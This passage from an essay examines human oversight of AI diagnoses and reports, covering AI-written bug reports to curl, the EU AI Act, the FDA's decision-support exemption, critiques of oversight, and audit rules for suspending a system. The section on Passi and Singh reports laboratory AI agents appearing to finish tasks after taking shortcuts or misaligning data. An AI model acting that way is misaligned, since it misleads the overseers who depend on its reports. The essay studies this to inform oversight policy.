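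The Ghostty user also disclosed the AI's part. Disclosure rules have had mixed results. The declaration on curl's form stopped working almost immediately, but SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reports that within weeks of Ghostty adopting a similar rule, about half of the code changes people proposed included a disclosure. Nobody has tested why the results differed, but curl was still paying for reports, so reporters might have feared losing money if they admitted to using AI.

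In medicine, disclosure also matters because the doctor may consult the same AI. If a patient presents ChatGPT's suggestion as their own hunch and the doctor then gets the same answer from ChatGPT, the doctor may think that two sources agree when there is only one.

Finally, the Ghostty user talked to the developers before sending everything. Experts can reject a bad diagnosis sooner if they can ask questions. Patients can answer questions about their own symptoms even if they understand little of the diagnosis, but someone who has pasted in an AI's report on code they have never used may only be able to paste the questions back into the AI.

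A polished report used to be some indication that its writer had taken care, but AI has made polish a poor guide. A developer of the drawing tool tldraw says this of proposed code changes, which can now look professional even when nobody has thought about them. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts in which developers discussed the growing burden of such material. The posts came from 15 online threads, so the study can describe the complaints but not measure how often the problem occurs.

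### Who pays for the checking

The writer Nadia Eghbal, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, calls a contribution "extractive" when it costs more to review than it is worth to the project. For a diagnosis that someone brings to an expert, let v be the chance that it is right, n the chance that the expert did not already have it if it is right, B the benefit of a new correct diagnosis and C the cost of checking. Reading it is worthwhile on average when

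v × n × B > C

A chatbot user can send an expert more diagnoses without raising v or n. Both may even fall, because many people will ask similar models about the same problem. Stenberg says curl now easily gets very detailed duplicate reports.

The person who submits a report does almost none of the work of checking it. curl paid an average reward of about $1,100, so a report with a 1% chance of being genuine was worth $11 on average to its sender, even though it could take up 12 hours of the team's time. In 2025 Stenberg considered charging reporters a fee, refundable if the report was good, but thought it hostile for an open project. He also suspected that many reporters sincerely believed they were helping, and they would not learn from a fee or a smaller reward that they were wrong.

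Suppose 100 people each send experts a report, and 5 of the reports are right. If each report takes 3 hours to check, the experts spend 300 hours. Now suppose each person first spends half an hour trying to reproduce the fault, and this eliminates four out of five wrong reports and none of the right ones. The experts then receive 24 reports and spend 72 hours checking them, while the reporters spend 50 hours. The total falls from 300 hours to 122, and the same 5 faults get fixed. Reproducing a fault may only mean running a file that the AI has written and seeing whether the program crashes, which many people who can't program could do.

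Lay people who choose which AI diagnoses to bring to experts act as referrers, but if they pass on every diagnosis, the experts have to do all the selecting.

Patients have better reasons to be selective about which AI diagnoses they bring to a doctor than people who report bugs for money have about their reports, because the result affects the patients' own health. They usually need the appointment anyway, so discussing an AI diagnosis adds a few minutes. But they have fewer ways to test a diagnosis at home. They can check whether the AI got their age, medicines and symptoms right, and leave out any suggestion that depends on a symptom they don't have.

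curl has ended up sharing the checking more widely. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can comment on whether they are real and help to fix them. Stenberg admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report, and that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. Hospitals can't publish a patient's chatbot conversation for strangers to assess, so in medicine the checking will mostly remain with the doctor who hears about it.

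## Rules on who may oversee, and the dispute about them

When a clinic, rather than a patient, uses AI to make a diagnosis, the law may determine whether anyone has to check the answer and what that person needs to know. The European Union and the United States have approached this quite differently, and neither has clearly settled how much the reviewer must know.

### The European duties

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary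 competence, training and authority", and to support them.

Neither article defines "competence". In the clinic, it could mean the ability to run the software, which the assistant learned in an afternoon, or the ability to recognise a melanoma, which takes years to learn. Interpreting the output correctly could also mean different things. An assistant who understands that "melanoma, 70%" is a probability has interpreted it correctly in one sense, but may not know whether the mole is a melanoma.

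A regulator could argue that the word "necessary" requires knowledge of skin disease, because nobody can sensibly override a wrong diagnosis without some way of recognising one. The clinic could answer that its assistant only refers patients, and that Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Article 26 also leaves other national laws in force, so a country that allows only doctors to diagnose cancer can still enforce that rule.

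The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It does not require a second person to confirm an AI-generated diagnosis.

Some of the deployer's other duties, such as keeping the system's logs for at least six months, take little medical knowledge. The deployer must also suspend a system that it has reason to think is dangerous. This duty falls on the organisation, so the clinic can't meet it just by giving the assistant a stop button.

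The EU has postponed the duties in *Article 14* and *Article 26*. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices.

A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticises the Act for relying on providers to make overseers aware of automation bias while neglecting its causes in design and context. For example, a provider can display a warning but can't give the assistant more than two minutes per patient. Awareness may also not be enough to prevent the bias. The physicians in Pakistan had all taken a course on evaluating AI output, yet they scored lower when GPT-4o's suggestions contained planted errors.

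### The American exemption

In the United States, Congress exempted decision-support software from FDA regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms or a laboratory result, and it must support or advise a health care professional. Its developer must also intend that professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

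The FDA explained how it interprets these criteria in guidance dated January 29, 2026, which the consultancy Innolitics has transcribed as *2026 FDA Guidance*. The clinic's mole software doesn't qualify because it analyses a photograph, so it is a device no matter who uses it. A program that read the Boston patient's records and suggested lupus to a doctor might qualify, but not if it was meant for emergencies, because the FDA assumes that professionals making urgent decisions won't have time to review the software's reasons.

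For software to meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested it and which patients their data came from. The FDA also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. In one of its examples, the FDA assumes a professional with "sufficient time and training to understand the practice guidelines" behind the advice.

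That example comes closest to requiring domain expertise, but it describes the user a developer should have in mind, and the guidance is not binding. The exemption requires a health care professional, not a specialist in the disease. It also doesn't require anyone to measure whether professionals who review the software's reasons catch its mistakes. This is a serious weakness, because the software is spared the FDA's own checks on the grounds that a professional will review it, and if that review catches few mistakes, the patient is protected by neither.

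Software that advises patients or caregivers can't use the exemption, even if it explains the basis for its advice. The FDA regards such software as a device, though it chooses not to enforce its device requirements for some low-risk software. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that consumer tools based on generative AI were spreading, but that no medical device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. So someone at home who asks a chatbot about a mole usually has no professional to review the answer and is using a product the FDA hasn't evaluated.

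The FDA asked for advice on generative AI tools in August 2026, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency suggested rating each function by how far the software directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper is not a policy, and it doesn't settle which functions count as devices, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington thinks formal policy could take several months or years. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA has received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice.

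### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Some critics think laws like these make matters worse. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to provide the required oversight, so the policies create "a false sense of security" and let vendors and agencies "shirk accountability" for harm. Green proposes that institutions do the overseeing instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works, then win democratic approval before adopting it.

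Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined high-profile accidents with automated systems and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what happened. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. In a clinic, that operator would be the assistant who approved the AI's diagnosis.

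In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe how overseeing AI could affect a specialist. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. To override it, the doctor must document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable for delaying cancer treatment if the AI turns out to be right. They conclude that this kind of oversight moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

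Abulibdeh et al. want the law to shift liability the other way, to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They also want community-owned bodies with the authority to suspend harmful systems. Doctors' organisations agree about liability. The AMA, the largest association of American physicians, wants limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups made a similar case to the FDA, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That is a good reason, although these groups have an obvious interest in the conclusion.

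The experiments with lay people and clinicians support much of Green's factual claim. But the claim is too sweeping if it means that reviewers can't help at all, since even lay people could help choose which moles to refer. Elish's claim about blame rests on widely publicized accidents, which show that reviewers sometimes take the blame unfairly, but not how often.

### What blame can change

Suppose the clinic holds its assistant responsible for every error that gets through. In the earlier example, the assistant referred 210 of every 1,000 moles to the dermatologist, including 20 of the AI's 50 errors. A worried assistant will flag more. In a standard signal-detection model, an assistant with the same skill who catches 70% of the errors will also flag about 47% of the correct diagnoses. The dermatologist then finds 35 errors but has to see 486 moles.

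If the clinic reprimands the assistant whenever a flagged mole proves harmless or the AI proves right, the assistant will flag less, and could end up catching 10% of the errors and flagging 3% of the correct diagnoses. The dermatologist would then see about 34 moles and find 5 errors. The doctor with the thyroid patient faces similar pressure if overriding the AI carries more legal risk than following it.

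Holding the assistant accountable changes how many cases they flag, but not how well they can tell wrong diagnoses from right ones. It can still make them take more care with tasks they are able to do, such as photographing the right mole. It would prevent more harm if the company that can retrain the software and the clinic that can give its staff more time were also held accountable.

### Giving the reviewer what the job requires

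Another response to bad oversight is to give reviewers what they need, as the AI Act tries to do. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks, in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of what it does, meaningful control, and timely intervention. Their list resembles the four conditions for reviewing medical AI, and they likewise think a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

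Passi and Singh go further than the Act in one respect, recommending that organisations assign oversight only when overseers have the time, training, authority and "domain expertise" to intervene meaningfully. In the laboratory they studied, an agent could appear to finish a task when it had taken a shortcut or misaligned the data, and people who didn't know the field's methods could easily have accepted the result. They also share Elish's worry about blame, so they are not defending human review as organisations usually practise it.

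This position is hard to test because its defenders can explain any failure by saying that the conditions weren't met. The very experienced radiologists who missed more than half of the wrong mammogram ratings had domain expertise, but they had never used the system and didn't know its weaknesses. To test the position fairly, a hospital would have to specify the conditions in advance, provide them, and then measure how many wrong and right diagnoses its reviewers rejected.

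Even under ideal conditions, overriding a more accurate AI may not be worthwhile. Those conditions help most when they give an expert time to gather new evidence, such as a biopsy.

### Places with no expert to ask

Domain expertise is the one requirement that many clinics can't meet. The law professor Nicholson Price argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that individual clinicians are poorly prepared to govern AI. In an interview with Michigan Law, he adds that they are often not there. If an AI tool can do an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers, a clinic without one gains nothing from it.

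Price wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with little expert oversight. If a person stays involved, the hospital should define that person's job, because someone who explains results kindly to patients might be bad at checking whether the results are right.

Legal scholars in South Africa make a related argument based on the human right to health. The right covers the quality of care and access to it, so a rule that protects quality by requiring an expert can violate the right where there are no experts. They mention software that detects malaria in remote parts of India and signs of oxygen deprivation in newborns in rural Nigeria. They propose that the state certify such systems before anyone uses them. This would move oversight from the user to a public institution, which would remain responsible for safety.

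The screening services for eye disease and tuberculosis support this position for narrow questions with a fixed rule about what to do next. But validation in one place may not hold in another. The Regulatory Review describes Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings. Clinics without specialists are the least likely to resemble the hospitals where developers collect their data. A national certification body would need its own experts, though a small team could evaluate software for thousands of clinics.

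Open-ended diagnosis is harder to validate in this way. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA acknowledges in a discussion paper that it may be unreasonable to test generative AI on every possible input, just as nobody can test a medical student on every clinical situation. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Patients would then depend heavily on that monitoring, including in clinics with no one to do it.

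### Who can stop the system

Approving each diagnosis and deciding when to stop the system require different information, so removing the expert who does the first does not necessarily remove the person who can do the second. An expert who approves one patient's result can block that result but may not notice that the system has become less accurate. Most of the physicians listening to heart sounds did not notice when their AI began to give only wrong answers.

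In the eye-screening example, a new camera made the software miss more disease, and the share of cleared patients who had retinopathy rose from about 3.5% to 7.6%. Suppose specialists audit 300 cleared patients, and the programme suspends the software if 18 or more have the disease. If accuracy had not changed, the programme would wrongly suspend the software in about one audit in 50. With the new camera, it would suspend the software in nearly nine audits out of ten.

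A manager who knows nothing about eyes could apply that rule. Specialists would still have to grade the 300 patients, and someone would have to decide in advance how much missed disease to tolerate. The manager would also need the authority to suspend the service and another way to examine waiting patients. If a clinic removes the reviewer without giving anyone this job, it loses the ability to stop the system, and keeping an assistant to press "approve" wouldn't restore it.

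Audits would also catch some emergencies too late, such as an update that makes the software label every mole harmless. The assistant would probably notice that by the end of the morning. This is a good reason to let the people who use a system pause it, and to give them someone to call, even if they never judge a diagnosis.

### Answering for the treatment

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue for keeping a doctor involved even though they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. Choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and they don't think that decision always has a correct answer. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their October commentary.

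A frail patient with a slow-growing skin cancer might prefer to leave it untreated, even if a guideline recommends surgery. Parsons and Rodman think that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine and that "someone must answer for that deviation". They also argue that a doctor who will see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.

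Parsons and Rodman add that this accountability is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. The clinic assistant who approves a diagnosis in a few seconds doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a busy dermatologist who signs whatever appears on the screen. Parsons and Rodman therefore don't defend the signature as a safeguard. Their argument also concerns treatment, so it doesn't show that a human has to check each diagnosis first.

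Whether accountable doctors make better decisions is a factual question. Accountability might make a doctor more attentive to the patient's wishes, but it might also lead the doctor to order tests mainly to avoid being sued. Having a stake in the outcome also doesn't enable a doctor to recognize a wrong diagnosis. If the AI mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole, the doctor could conscientiously discuss treatment with the patient and still miss the cancer.

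Accountability also matters after an error, when an injured patient may want an explanation, an apology and compensation. A company or hospital is better able to pay than an individual, and the maker of LumineticsCore already accepts legal liability for its eye-screening system. But a company that has never met the patient can't easily explain why one treatment suited that patient better than another. Different parties could therefore explain the decision and pay for the error.

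### What evidence could settle

Part of the dispute would end if hospitals and researchers collected the right data.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers reject enough wrong diagnoses and few enough right ones? | Fact | Reviewers' decisions compared with audited diagnoses |
| Do better working conditions improve review? | Fact | A trial that gives some reviewers more time, training and authority |
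| Are patients without specialists better off with AI alone than with their present care? | Fact | Trials that follow patients' health in those places |
| Does legal liability make clinicians more careful or more defensive? | Fact | Comparisons of decisions under different liability rules |
| How many missed cancers are acceptable in return for wider access? | Values | Public decisions, informed by measured error rates |
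| Who should compensate a patient whom the AI harmed? | Responsibility | Legislation, contracts and courts |
| Should a human always answer for a treatment decision? | Responsibility | Ethical argument and the wishes of patients |

Green and Price largely agree on the facts about individual reviewers. They emphasise different remedies because Green wants to stop agencies from adopting faulty algorithms and Price wants to bring working ones to people who lack doctors. Price may not disagree much with the physicians Parsons and Rodman either. A clinic could use a validated AI to diagnose a patient without expert review and still have a nurse or a doctor on a video call discuss the treatment and take responsibility for it.

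A clinic can reasonably blame its assistant for photographing the wrong arm, which the assistant could have avoided, but not for failing to recognise a melanoma that the AI had called harmless, even if the assistant's name is on the approval. The people who chose an assistant to approve the AI's diagnoses, and the people who sold the clinic a system that relied on this, had more power to prevent the error.
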